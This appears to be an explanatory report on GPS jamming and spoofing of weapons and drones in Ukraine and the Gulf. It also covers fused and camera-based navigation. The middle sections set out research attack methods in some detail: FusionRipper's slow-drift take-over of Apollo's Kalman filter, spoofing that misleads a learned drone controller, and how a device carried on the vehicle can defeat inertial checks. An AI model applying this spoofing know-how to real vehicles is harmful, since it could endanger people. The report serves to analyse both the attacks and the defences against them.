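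GMLRS, the guided rocket that HIMARS launchers fire, has no public hit rate. CNN gave its normal accuracy as about 3 metres and reported that Ukraine had fired some 9,500 HIMARS rockets by February 2023. Five US, British and Ukrainian sources told CNN that jamming had made the rockets less and less effective, as Euromaidan Press (2023) relayed. US officials responded by repeatedly updating the software in the rockets and their targeting system, and Russia changed its jamming in turn, according to Defense One (2023).

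Ukrainian officials disagreed about how badly jamming had affected HIMARS. One told the Post that the system had become "completely ineffective", but the newspaper also reported that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, though jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. An earlier RUSI commentary put the rocket's expected accuracy at 15 metres anyway, compared with 2 metres in US Army tests. A 15-metre miss on a single shot is therefore weak evidence of jamming, but it is enough to miss a pontoon bridge. In January 2024 Ukraine's command asked for unguided M26 cluster rockets as an alternative, because they scatter submunitions over a wide area and have no receiver to jam.

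The Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) combines a small glide bomb, the GBU-39, with a rocket motor, and has a range of about 160 kilometres. Russian jamming kept many of them from hitting their targets, three people told Reuters (*Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming*, 2024). Yet nearly 90% of the GBU-39s dropped from Ukrainian aircraft hit their targets, according to the assessments in the Post, so the bomb's receiver is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the GLSDB's misses. A ground launch adds the stress of a rocket and can mean a longer flight through jamming.

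William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that a weapon that experts took to be the GLSDB had failed "for multiple reasons", including jamming and logistics. Reuters's *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reported that by March 2025 the United States was ready to resume deliveries of the GLSDB to Ukraine after it was upgraded to resist jamming. According to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*, testers had fired 19 of the upgraded bombs, and the upgrade included reinforcing connections inside the weapon. The results in combat are not public.

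### Drones lost to spoofing, and ships near Hormuz

Colonel Ivan Pavlenko of Ukraine's general staff told a symposium that Ukraine had lost nearly 100 drones to GPS spoofing, Kyiv Post reported. The report doesn't give the period or the number of drones flown, so it doesn't establish a loss rate. Russian jamming and spoofing from the Kaliningrad region were still affecting the routes of Ukrainian attack drones in November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026).

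Interference in the Gulf was on a larger scale. On one day in March 2026, Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation on more than 1,000 commercial vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea, according to the Belfer Center paper, which relies on press reports. As with airliners, much of this disruption may have been collateral, so the count shows how wide an area an armed force can cover but does not measure the effect on any weapon.

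### How Russia and Ukraine have adapted

Russia's glide bombs also depend on satellite navigation. By early 2025 Russia was dropping about 3,500 a month, according to JAPCC's *Countering Russia’s Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine*. Ukraine had by then deployed Lima, a station that both jams receivers and spoofs them by feeding them false data. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Lima's developers credited it with a sharp drop in the bombs' accuracy. SOFX's *Ukraine's Lima jammer behind successful disruption of Russian glide bomb strikes* cites Russian sources who said that it now took up to 16 bombs to hit a target reliably. If "reliably" means nine times in ten, each bomb had about a 13% chance of hitting when 16 were needed. The Russian account is more credible than the developers' because Russian sources have no interest in exaggerating Lima's effect.

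Russia responded with better antennas. Its glide bombs went from four antenna elements to eight in 2024 and twelve in 2025, and a sixteen-element version later entered mass production, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). Mukhina's *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (2026) reported that drones with twenty-element antennas were due that September.

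Drozdova's analysis used satellite images to test the effect. Ukrainian soldiers mostly shelter in tree lines and buildings, so bombs that miss tend to land in open fields. In one area near Selydove in June 2025, the analysts counted 704 craters, of which 285 lay outside fields. Bombs falling at random would have left about 218 there, so the count was 1.3 times what chance would give. On part of the Huliaipole front in May to July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

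This is the best recent evidence on either side because it has a denominator and does not depend on a military's own claims. However, the analysts did not know what the Russians were aiming at, and the ratio depends on the landscape. If 31% of the land near Selydove was not field, the ratio there could not exceed 3.2 even if every bomb hit its target, so the ratios for the two areas are not fully comparable. The rise is still large and is consistent with the use of the new antennas. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, which the analysts thought might be due to Ukrainian countermeasures.

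Lima's operators make much bigger claims about missiles. The unit's commander told The Kyiv Independent, in *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, that the stations had diverted 58 of 59 Kinzhals, a fast air-launched Russian missile. He also said that Iskander ballistic missiles were missing by 100 metres to more than a kilometre instead of about 10 metres. Maksym Skoretsky, the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, confirmed the Kinzhal figure. Both sources are on the side that uses Lima, and its manufacturer sells it to the state. Ukraine's air force counted only 86 Kinzhals in the first four years of the war, so the claim implies that Russia launched an unusually large share of them after mid-2025. A video of one missile falling in a field is evidence that Lima can work, but not that it succeeds 98% of the time.

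The manufacturer also says that Lima has jammed more than 20,500 Shahed drones in 18 months, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*. Jamming a drone achieves less than stopping it because, as Skoretsky pointed out, a diverted weapon still comes down somewhere with its warhead intact. According to the same article, a weapon on inertial navigation drifts about 2 kilometres for every 100 kilometres flown. A heading error of just over one degree would produce that much drift. This may be why Russia has begun to fit Geran drones with magnetometers, which work as compasses and need no radio signal (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine finds Russia’s Geran drones fitted with a compass*).

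Anti-jam protection used to be found mainly on aircraft, but Western armies are now adding it to artillery, according to Army Times' *US, allies rush to refit their big guns with GPS protections*. Both sides also use weapons that depend less on satellites. Britain's Storm Shadow missile compares the terrain below it with a stored map, and some Geran drones now navigate by stored images of the ground, as Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

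Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in December 2026 that jamming over Kyiv was blocking both GPS and the radio links to Shahed drones. Drones with autonomous guidance were still getting through, and an attack on 2 December killed at least nine people in the capital. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that he described the strikes as practically random. If he is right, jamming had made the drones much less accurate but had not kept them away from the city.

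## Does combining satellite navigation with other sensors defeat a spoofer?

A receiver's own checks can miss a spoofed position, but comparing that position with data from other sensors may still expose it. Most navigation systems make this comparison in a Kalman filter. Experiments on software for self-driving cars and small drones suggest that a good filter usually keeps the position error caused by a spoofer well under a metre. But when the other sensors are less reliable, a spoofer can take complete control of the filter's position estimate.

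### How a Kalman filter treats a false position

The filter stores an estimate and a variance for each quantity it tracks. The variance is the expected square of the estimate's error, so a variance of 9 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 3 metres. For position along a single line, x is the estimate and P is its variance. The filter repeats three steps.

It first predicts x by adding the distance that the inertial sensors have measured since the last step, and it increases P because those sensors have errors.

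When a satellite fix z arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction. The difference, z − x, is the innovation. If the fix has a variance of R, the innovation should have a variance of P + R, and the filter rejects the fix if

(z − x)² ÷ (P + R) > 3.841

This is the innovation test. Its usual threshold is 3.841, or 1.96 squared. A genuine fix exceeds it about one time in twenty if the errors follow a normal distribution and the filter's variances are right.

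If the fix passes, the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction K of the innovation:

new x = x + K(z − x), where K = P ÷ (P + R)

The fraction K is the Kalman gain. The correction also reduces the filter's variance to (1 − K)P, because the filter now has more information.

A large P loosens the test and raises the gain, so an uncertain filter accepts fixes with larger errors and moves its estimate further toward each one. The table gives the limits for a single false fix when the GPS variance is 1 square metre and the prediction is exactly right.

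| Filter variance P | Gain K | Largest error that passes | Shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m² | 0.01 | 2.0 m | 0.02 m |
| 1 m² | 0.5 | 2.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 9 m² | 0.9 | 6.2 m | 5.6 m |

Suppose that a second sensor, also with a variance of 1 square metre, supplies the correct position immediately afterwards. In the middle row, the estimate is 1.4 metres off and its variance has fallen to 0.5. The correct position passes the test and reduces the error by a third. In the bottom row, a single false fix has left the estimate 5.6 metres off with a variance of only 0.9. The test value for the correct position is therefore about 16, and the filter rejects it.

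A spoofer can stay far below the test's threshold by shifting the false position slowly. Each false fix that passes the test moves the filter's estimate a little, and the filter compares the next fix with a prediction based on that shifted estimate. The test therefore limits how fast a spoofer can move the estimated position, but not how far.

### FusionRipper and the take-over effect

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this protection works in Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's filter receives inertial measurements 200 times a second, a GPS fix once a second, and a lidar position, found by matching laser scans with a stored map, five times a second. In normal driving the combined position estimate was accurate to about 5 centimetres. The filter is an ordinary Kalman filter with an innovation test, so the attack targeted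 conventional signal processing.

To find the most that any spoofer could achieve, the researchers first had a program search for the false GPS positions that would push the car's estimated position furthest sideways. It did this for each ten-second window of a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California. In 71% of the windows, even the best attack moved the estimate less than 50 centimetres, while a car on a local road has to move about 90 centimetres to leave the pavement. The first false fix could shift the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five lidar positions then corrected it before the next GPS fix arrived. With artificial data free of sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate more than 8 centimetres.

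But in 14% of the windows the shift grew exponentially and exceeded 2 metres. The estimate had moved so far that the lidar positions failed the innovation test, so the filter discarded them and relied on the false GPS positions. Shen, Won and colleagues call this the take-over effect, and it works the same way as the bottom row of the table. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's variance was high, and about 12 times as high when the lidar reported a high variance. Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching caused these periods of uncertainty.

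The shift also grew exponentially when the researchers removed the lidar from the artificial data. That setup is closer to a cheap drone's, which may have no source of absolute position except satellites.

A spoofer outside the car cannot see the filter's variances, so FusionRipper, the researchers' attack, begins with a small constant offset while the attacker watches the car. If the car starts to wander within its lane, the filter's uncertainty is probably high, and the attacker enlarges the offset rapidly. The researchers tested the attack on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a South Korean dataset. When the attack could last two minutes, it succeeded from at least 97% of starting points in every drive if the aim was to push the car off the road, and from at least 91.3% if the aim was to push it into the oncoming lane. Success took about half a minute on average. On the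 Apollo drive, false positions chosen at random succeeded 3.7% of the time for the first aim and 0.2% for the second.

Those rates assume the best attack settings for each drive, which the researchers found by trying many combinations. When they chose the settings on four drives and applied them to a fifth, the success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker needs other cars of the same model to find good settings in advance, and Shen, Won and colleagues estimated the search would take up to half a day. The attacker also has to follow the victim and measure its position to within centimetres in real time. Tripling the assumed measurement and spoofing errors, to about 17 centimetres, reduced success on the Apollo drive to 84.3% and 74.2%.

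The team inserted false positions into recorded data and never spoofed a real car. It had no suitable map for the five South Korean drives, so it substituted perfect lidar positions, which probably made the attack harder. In a simulator running the whole Apollo system, the spoofed car hit a road barrier in one test and a stop sign in another. The team warned 29 companies before publication, and Synced (2021) reported that 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix.

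Shen, Won and colleagues also tested an open-source filter that ETH Zürich developed for drones. FusionRipper succeeded every time, but random false positions also reached the off-road distance in 95.9% of cases and the distance to the oncoming lane in 72.5%. The 95.9% figure means little, because this filter's normal error on the drive was already 1.17 metres. The 72.5% figure is better evidence that a less accurate filter is easier to mislead, even for a spoofer with no strategy. The protection that fusion gives a drone therefore depends heavily on the quality and tuning of its sensors, not only on their number.

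The original study found little connection between the car's motion and the take-over effect. But Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) that the filter, whose prediction step uses the car's acceleration and rotation, is easier to capture when the car is accelerating or cruising at high speed. By timing the spoofing to these moments, they raised off-road success from 59.5% to 82% and oncoming-lane success from 45.5% to 73.5%. The average time for an off-road attack fell from 20.2 seconds with FusionRipper to 16.6 seconds. Their lower baseline also suggests that the attack's success rate is not fixed at the 97% reported in the original study. According to the same paper, Apollo kept this fusion method up to version 10.0.

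Missiles and drones accelerate harder than cars, so the finding may matter for them, but these experiments did not include any.

Estimates of a device's tilt can have the same weakness as estimates of its position. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on filters that combine readings from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer to estimate tilt. Falsifying one sensor's readings was enough to change the estimate if the filter gave that sensor the most weight. A survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles by Zhang and colleagues similarly treats a false measurement as affecting the rest of the system only if it dominates the combined estimate.

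### A drone steered by reinforcement learning

Apollo's filter was conventional, as was everything from its position estimate to the steering. In some newer drones, a neural network steers using the position from a Kalman filter. Engineers often train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and a program adjusts its weights to favour the actions that produce the most reward.

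Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, studied a drone of this kind at Korea University. Every tenth of a second, the network received the distance and direction to the target and a depth image, which records the distance to whatever is in front of the drone. It then chose a speed and a turn. The distance and direction to the target depended on the drone's estimated position, which in their design comes from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot.

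They first tested how far a spoofer could drag PX4's position estimate without detection. PX4 expresses its innovation test as a ratio and rejects any fix with a ratio above 1. In a simulation, they gave the autopilot false positions that moved away from the true one in small steps, and the ratio stayed below 1 throughout. Over 35 seconds, the estimate moved about 39 metres (0.00035 degrees of latitude) from the true position, or roughly 1 metre per second.

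The paper gives the size of each three-second step as both 0.00003 degrees and 0.0003 degrees. The smaller figure equals 3.3 metres per step, or 1.1 metres per second, which fits the other results. The larger one would mean a drift of 11 metres per second.

The researchers then tested the network in a different simulator, AirSim, and shifted its position input by 0.1 metres every tenth of a second to match the drift they had measured. An obstacle stood 100 metres ahead of the drone, and the target was 150 metres ahead. The drone flew around the obstacle and reached the target when its position input was correct, but it hit the obstacle when the input was shifted, whether the target was directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side.

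This is good evidence that a plausible amount of undetected drift can cause a collision, but it does not show how often this would happen. Jung and colleagues give no success rate, and they tested the filter and the network separately because connecting them was difficult. In a combined system, the drone's evasive turns might have changed how the filter responded. A real attacker would also have to know the drone's true position throughout, by radar or by sight.

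It is harder to say whether the learned controller made the drone more vulnerable. The false position entered through a conventional filter and would have misled any autopilot that flies to a set of coordinates. A simpler drone with no obstacle sensors could hit an obstacle for the same reason. However, nobody had tampered with the depth image, so the network received correct information about the obstacle and still steered into it.

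Jung and colleagues blame the structure of the network for the drone's vulnerability to false target data. The first group of layers processes the depth image, and the distance and direction to the target enter at a later layer, where they can strongly influence the output. The same layers have to balance reaching the target against avoiding obstacles, so a false distance or direction can change the drone's action even when an obstacle is close. An engineer could write a separate rule that stops the drone whenever the depth image shows something too near, whatever the estimated position.

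That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. To do so, they would have needed to expose a conventional obstacle-avoidance system to the same drift, or rearrange the network and repeat the flights. The stopping rule needs only the depth image, so an engineer could also add it to a drone with a learned controller.

Researchers often try to make these networks robust by training them on inputs with small, calculated disturbances. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a study of drones that must keep clear of other aircraft, explains that spoofing is statistically different because it produces a large, persistent shift in position. The attacker also needs no access to the network. A network that tolerates the calculated disturbances may therefore still fail under spoofing, so engineers need to test it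 against spoofed positions as well.

### Inertial cross-checks

An inertial unit is the cheapest check on a satellite receiver because almost every drone already has one. During spoofing, its measurements gradually diverge from the satellite fixes, which shows up in the innovation, the difference between a satellite measurement and the navigation filter's prediction. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of phone research, describes methods that compare the spread of innovations with and without spoofing, or that average the two sensors' estimates over a period. Adding up innovations can expose a drift that passes every individual test, because random errors largely cancel out while a steady error accumulates.

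Inertial drift limits all of these methods. A spoofer that shifts the reported position by 0.3 metres per second causes an error of 18 metres in a minute, about the same as the error from an accelerometer that is off by a thousandth of gravity. A check that relies on such an accelerometer cannot reliably distinguish the two, although a more accurate one would force the spoofer to shift the position more slowly to avoid detection.

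Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, tested the check on real autopilot hardware running PX4. They sent the false positions over a data link because South Korea prohibits transmitting false GPS signals. PX4 accepted even a constant false position while the hardware moved, although a check that added up the innovations could have caught it. When the attacking device tried to imitate the vehicle's motion using only its own inertial sensor, its position estimate drifted away from PX4's, and PX4's test ratio rose far above 1. When the device also accounted for how its earlier false positions had affected the target's filter, the ratio stayed below 0.014.

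This last attack worked because the attacking device moved with the target, as if mounted on it. That is a serious threat to a delivery drone that strangers can touch, but much less so to an enemy's missile in flight. An inertial check remains useful against a distant spoofer because the spoofer has to estimate the vehicle's motion from outside.

Another type of check predicts the vehicle's motion from the commands that its controller sends to the motors or steering. In earlier tests, this worked on small drones when the spoofer tried to move them about 50 metres. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applied one such method, SAVIOR, to cars and found it only slightly better than random guessing. A car's motion at speed is difficult to model, and half a metre of error is enough to take it out of its lane. The drone result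 is more relevant to weapons, but an error of much less than 50 metres can make a small warhead miss.

### What to do with a sensor that fails the test

A filter that rejects a false fix may accept the same fix later. Suppose the spoofer holds its false position 6 metres from the true one. When the filter's variance is 1 square metre, it rejects the fix because the limit is 2.8 metres. It then continues on inertial measurements alone, and its variance grows with every prediction. Once the variance reaches 9 square metres, the limit is 6.2 metres, so the filter accepts the false fix and its estimate moves 5.4 metres towards it. Jamming can also make spoofing easier, because the variance grows while the receiver has no fix.

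An autopilot can prevent this by refusing to re-admit a receiver after repeated rejections. Jung and colleagues note that some vehicles treat a long run of rejected fixes as a sign of spoofing and stop using the sensor. Their experiment did not test this response, because none of their false positions triggered a rejection. However, a receiver with a brief, harmless fault remains shut out, and an enemy who only wants to deny the drone its satellite position can send an obviously false one, with the same effect as jamming. It would be safer to re-admit the receiver only after an independent source of position agreed with it.

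For cars, lane markings can provide such a source. Shen, Luo and colleagues designed a defence called LD³. It uses a neural network to find the lane lines in a camera image and measures how far the car is from the middle of its lane. It then compares this distance with the distance implied by the fused position, and adds up the differences over time. On 562 recordings with simulated FusionRipper attacks, LD³ detected every attack, usually before the car was half a metre off course, and raised no false alarms. Here the neural network made the system harder to deceive because it supplied information that the Kalman filter did not already use.

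The recordings came from normal drives, and the researchers added the attack's effect mathematically. They also tested LD³ on a full-size, self-driving experimental vehicle, which stopped near the centre of its lane with the defence but left the lane without it. LD³ needs visible lane markings, although only 0.8% of the attack starting points examined led to a successful attack on stretches without them. An attacker who fully understood the defence could not push the car far enough to achieve the attack's goals. The researchers did not test simultaneous attacks on the lane camera and the satellite receiver.

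When the car detected an attack and braked but kept steering by the false position, more than 75% of the attacks on one motorway recording still succeeded. LD³ therefore gives more weight to the lane camera while the car brakes, and every car then stopped within its lane. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) also used a camera and a detailed map to correct the position after detecting an attack. They tested their method in a simulator and on public driving data.

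A winged drone cannot stop and wait, so it needs another way to navigate for the rest of the flight. One option is to authenticate the satellite signals at intervals. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) combines lidar with Chimera, a scheme that does this for civil GPS. Earlier versions of this approach used inertial sensors and wheel encoders to check the signals between authentications. The longer the interval, the more the result depends on those other sensors.

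Adding sensors also makes a system more expensive, larger and heavier. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues note that even a second inertial unit on a drone requires changes to the circuit board and the flight-control software. The second unit would also drift, so it could not replace the missing position. To recover its position, a drone needs a sensor that can compare its surroundings with something whose location it has stored, as the lidar in Apollo does with its map.

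## Can navigation by camera or terrain replace satellites, and can it be deceived?

Cruise missiles found their position from stored maps of the ground more than a decade before GPS was complete. Some drones in Ukraine now do the same with a camera and a neural network. With ordinary satellite maps, this method is less accurate than GPS and sometimes fails, but a GPS jammer has no direct effect on it. To disrupt it, an enemy has to hide or alter the ground or dazzle the camera, which usually requires access to places along the route.

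### Matching ground heights

Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM) compares the rise and fall of the ground with a stored height map. Golden (1980), in *Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM)*, traced the idea to a late-1950s proposal by the aircraft maker Chance-Vought. According to the Belfer Center paper on navigation without GPS, the system entered service in 1983.

The missile carries a radar altimeter, which sends pulses downward and times the echoes to measure the height above the ground. Subtracting this from the missile's height above sea level gives the elevation of the ground. After a series of measurements, the computer compares the row of elevations with the heights at different places on the stored map. It takes the place with the smallest average difference as the missile's position and uses it to correct the inertial navigation.

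Suppose the measured elevations are 112, 118, 131 and 127 metres. One stretch of the map has elevations of 110, 119, 130 and 128, an average difference of 1.25 metres. Another has 124, 121, 115 and 109, an average difference of 12.25 metres, so the first is a much better match. Real profiles are longer, which makes a chance match less likely. Over a plain where heights vary by only a metre or two, many stretches fit about equally well, and small measurement errors determine which fits best. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, and Golden described TERCOM as an all-weather method for day and night.

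### Matching pictures near the target

The Tomahawk cruise missile also carried a camera system, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), which entered service in 1986. It photographs the ground at a few selected places and matches the photographs with stored pictures. In *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994), Irani and Christ, two engineers who worked on DSMAC at Johns Hopkins University, rated it more precise than either TERCOM or the missile's GPS. Most attacks with a conventional warhead needed DSMAC.

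DSMAC discards most of the detail in a picture before matching it. Planners make the map by lowering the resolution of a reconnaissance image and subtracting the local average brightness. Each cell then becomes white if brighter than its surroundings and black if darker. The missile processes each video frame the same way, compares it with every possible position on the map, and counts the cells that match. The processing removes overall differences in brightness and contrast, which change with the weather and the hour, and keeps the pattern of light and dark areas, which changes less.

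At a wrong position, about half the cells agree by chance. If a frame has 1,000 independent cells, that share typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points either way, and the best of 10,000 wrong positions would reach about 56%. A true match of 75% would stand out, but one of 55% would not.

The missile takes several frames to avoid accepting a false match. The older version of DSMAC compared three frames in a row and accepted a position only if at least two of them fitted the missile's known speed, height and orientation. The newer version shifts each frame's results to allow for the missile's motion, then adds them all together. True matches reinforce each other while false ones average out, so the missile can find its position even when no single frame has a detectable match.

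TERCOM and DSMAC both use conventional signal processing. Planners could predict, though not perfectly, how reliably a scene would match before launch. For one test scene, they expected geometric errors to lower the match by 2% on average, but the actual loss was 8%.

### Why visual odometry drifts

Between map fixes, a missile relies on inertial navigation. A small drone has cheaper inertial sensors and often adds visual odometry, which estimates motion by comparing successive camera images. If a feature on the ground moves 50 pixels between two frames and each pixel covers 5 centimetres, the drone has moved 2.5 metres. The computer adds up these steps to estimate the distance and direction flown.

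Visual odometry needs no map, but it cannot correct an error once that error is in its position estimate. For example, the ground that a pixel covers depends on the drone's height, so if the height estimate is 2% too large, each movement it measures will be 2% too long. After 10 kilometres, the position is wrong by 200 metres.

A map fix stops this growth. Suppose the drone matches its camera image with a map once per kilometre, and its Kalman filter is set for an error of 20 metres in its own estimate and 10 metres in the fix. The gain K is then 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8, so each fix removes 80% of the error. The table keeps the gain constant and leaves out the fix's own error.

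| Distance flown | Error with odometry alone | Error just before a map fix | Error just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 20 m | 20 m | 4 m |
| 2 km | 40 m | 24 m | 4.8 m |
| 5 km | 100 m | 25 m | 5 m |
| 10 km | 200 m | 25 m | 5 m |

With the fixes, the error settles between 5 and 25 metres however far the drone flies. *UAV Pose Estimation using Cross-view Geolocalization with Satellite Imagery* (2018) describes an early design of this kind with a learned component. Two neural networks estimated the drone's position from satellite images, and a Kalman filter combined the result with visual odometry.

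### How a neural network matches a drone image with a map

Current systems usually work in two stages. In the first, called retrieval, a network converts each map tile and the camera image into separate lists of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same place, so the tile whose list is most similar to the camera image's is probably the right one. In the second stage, another network finds points that appear in both the camera image and the tile, and the computer calculates the camera's position from the geometry of those points.

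In *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (2025), Ye, Teng and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology compared 14 retrieval methods and 19 matching methods. They used 18,000 photographs, many taken at a slant, from civilian DJI drones over 15 Chinese cities. The learned methods were much better at retrieval. The best network ranked the right tile first 62.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for conventional template matching. The difference was smaller for matching. With the same retrieval network, the best learned matcher estimated 73.9% of positions to within 5 metres, compared with 52.5% for SIFT, an older hand-designed method.

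The choice of map made an even larger difference. The best system placed 74.1% of the full set of photographs within 5 metres on a detailed map the researchers had made with drones, but only 18.5% on satellite images from Google Earth. The satellite map was older and less sharp, and its height data had one point every 30 metres, which is too coarse to separate a roof from the street. For a target deep in enemy territory, the satellite figure is probably more relevant, although armed forces may have better images and height data than the public can get.

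Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization*, tested a system that matches images from a downward-facing camera to satellite maps, on longer flights over Qingdao and Changsha. The system's position was less than 25 metres off 81% of the time in Qingdao and 93% in Changsha, compared with 41% and 56% when they replaced its matching networks with SIFT. Its success rate on individual Qingdao flights ranged from 53% to 96%. These results exclude errors of more than 50 metres, so the real failure rate may be higher.

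Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, located drones by matching the arrangement of buildings instead of the appearance of the ground. A network marks the buildings in each image, and a conventional geometric method compares their shapes and spacing with a public database of building outlines. The system was tested on seven flights near Denver. It located the drone on all seven when the search area was 113 or 254 square kilometres, and on five when it was 452 square kilometres. A standard retrieval network failed on every flight in all three areas.

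In *Beyond Matching to Tiles*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate position and heading directly from the camera image and the four nearest map tiles. They used views from Google Earth and did not fly a real drone.

| Study | Material | Height above ground | Accuracy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, drone-made map | Photographs from 15 cities | 30–300 m | 74.1% within 5 m | 5.8% more than 20 m off |
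| Ye and colleagues, satellite map | Photographs from 15 cities | 30–300 m | 18.5% within 5 m | 41.5% more than 20 m off |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 flights over two cities | Varied | 18.7 m and 17.7 m on average, without errors over 50 m | At least 19% and 7% of positions 25 m or more off |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | 7 flights near Denver | 97–116 m | 4.3–40.7 m | 2 of 21 searches |
| Liu and colleagues | Google Earth views of four cities | Simulated | 8.6 m on average | 4 of 8 routes not completed |

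A low average error does not guarantee that a drone will reach its destination. When Liu and colleagues added simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light to the training data, the average error fell from 8.6 to 7.5 metres, but the number of routes the simulated drone completed also fell, from four of eight to two. With so few routes, the drop could be due to chance. But the system is also sensitive to a single large error, because it chooses map tiles around its last estimated position, and a bad estimate leads it to compare the next image with the wrong part of the map. In the take-over effect in Apollo's filter, one error similarly made the system discard the information that could have corrected it.

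Errors of 20 metres are too large for hitting a vehicle, but may be small enough to bring it into a camera tracker's view. Satellite navigation would still be more accurate wherever it works.

### What Ukraine and Russia say they use

Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones already navigate by camera. Konyk (2026), in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, quotes the ministry's account of drones that fly more than 50 kilometres behind the front, where Russia jams and spoofs satellite navigation. The ministry says an onboard algorithm finds the drone's position by comparing live images with stored high-resolution satellite data. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* adds that the system looks for roads, rivers and the contours of the landscape, and that an operator flies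 the drone to the target area.

*Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use. That total includes systems for target recognition and terminal guidance, so it does not show how many drones can navigate by matching camera images to a map. The ministry also says its camera navigation gives precise positions by day and night, but it provides no error or failure rate.

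DoD Solution, which develops software for Ukrainian drones, says its product is optimised for areas with active electronic warfare, according to UNITED24 Media's *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming*. The newsletter Trench Art describes only "basic terrain-matching systems" used as a backup on the strike drones of Ukraine's special operations forces.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that, on the Russian side, drone experts claimed the Tyuvik strike drone navigates with preloaded maps and image recognition. Together with the stored ground images in some Geran drones, these accounts are good evidence that both sides use map matching, but they are little help in judging how often it works.

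### Snow, darkness and ground that has changed

Cloud, smoke and fog can hide the ground from a camera. Even when the ground is visible, it may no longer look like the stored map. Shadows move during the day and disappear at night or under high cloud, and trees lose their leaves. DSMAC's planners estimated these effects for each scene. At set intervals they compared each stored map with a new reconnaissance image and made a new map if the scene had changed too much. A cheap drone that navigates by public satellite images may not get such careful preparation.

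DSMAC lit the ground with a powerful strobe at night. A drone can use a thermal camera instead, but it then has to match the thermal images to a map made in daylight. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *STHN*, trained a network to do this using thermal images taken between 9 pm and 4 am over desert and farmland. Its average error was about 12 metres when the true position could be up to 512 metres from the starting guess. The main tests assumed that a compass and a stabilised camera mount kept the images aligned with north.

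The older methods in that test mostly failed, but visibly. SIFT had a failure rate of 99.6%. LoFTR, a learned point matcher, had a failure rate of zero because it always gave an answer, but its average error of more than a kilometre made the answers useless. Such errors go unnoticed unless the navigation filter rejects them. The network that Xiao and colleagues designed for the task did not have this problem, so not all learned matchers have it.

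On one of Terlizzi and Fathian's flights near Denver, the network mistook patches of leftover snow for buildings. The system had briefly found the right location, but lost it as the false buildings accumulated and recovered it later in the flight. Its errors were also larger where buildings were few or evenly spaced. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a river and rows of near-identical small buildings made position estimates less accurate, because one part of the map looked much like another.

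Weather tests can make a system seem more robust than it is. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, snow raised the average error only from 7.5 to 8.6 metres, but they had trained the network on the same kind of artificial snow. *ReLATE* (2026), a paper on matching degraded drone images, notes that good results on clean images do not ensure stable results on degraded ones, and that some earlier robustness tests covered only a few conditions or a single dataset.

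These tests did not cover ground changed by shelling, since the drones flew over intact cities and countryside. Terlizzi and Fathian warn that their system becomes less reliable when building outlines are missing from the map or out of place. A town that has lost many buildings since it was photographed for the map would cause the reverse mismatch, because the map would show buildings that no longer exist. TERCOM should cope better, because a crater or a collapsed house changes the height of the ground far less than a hill does.

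### Jamming the altimeter and dazzling the camera

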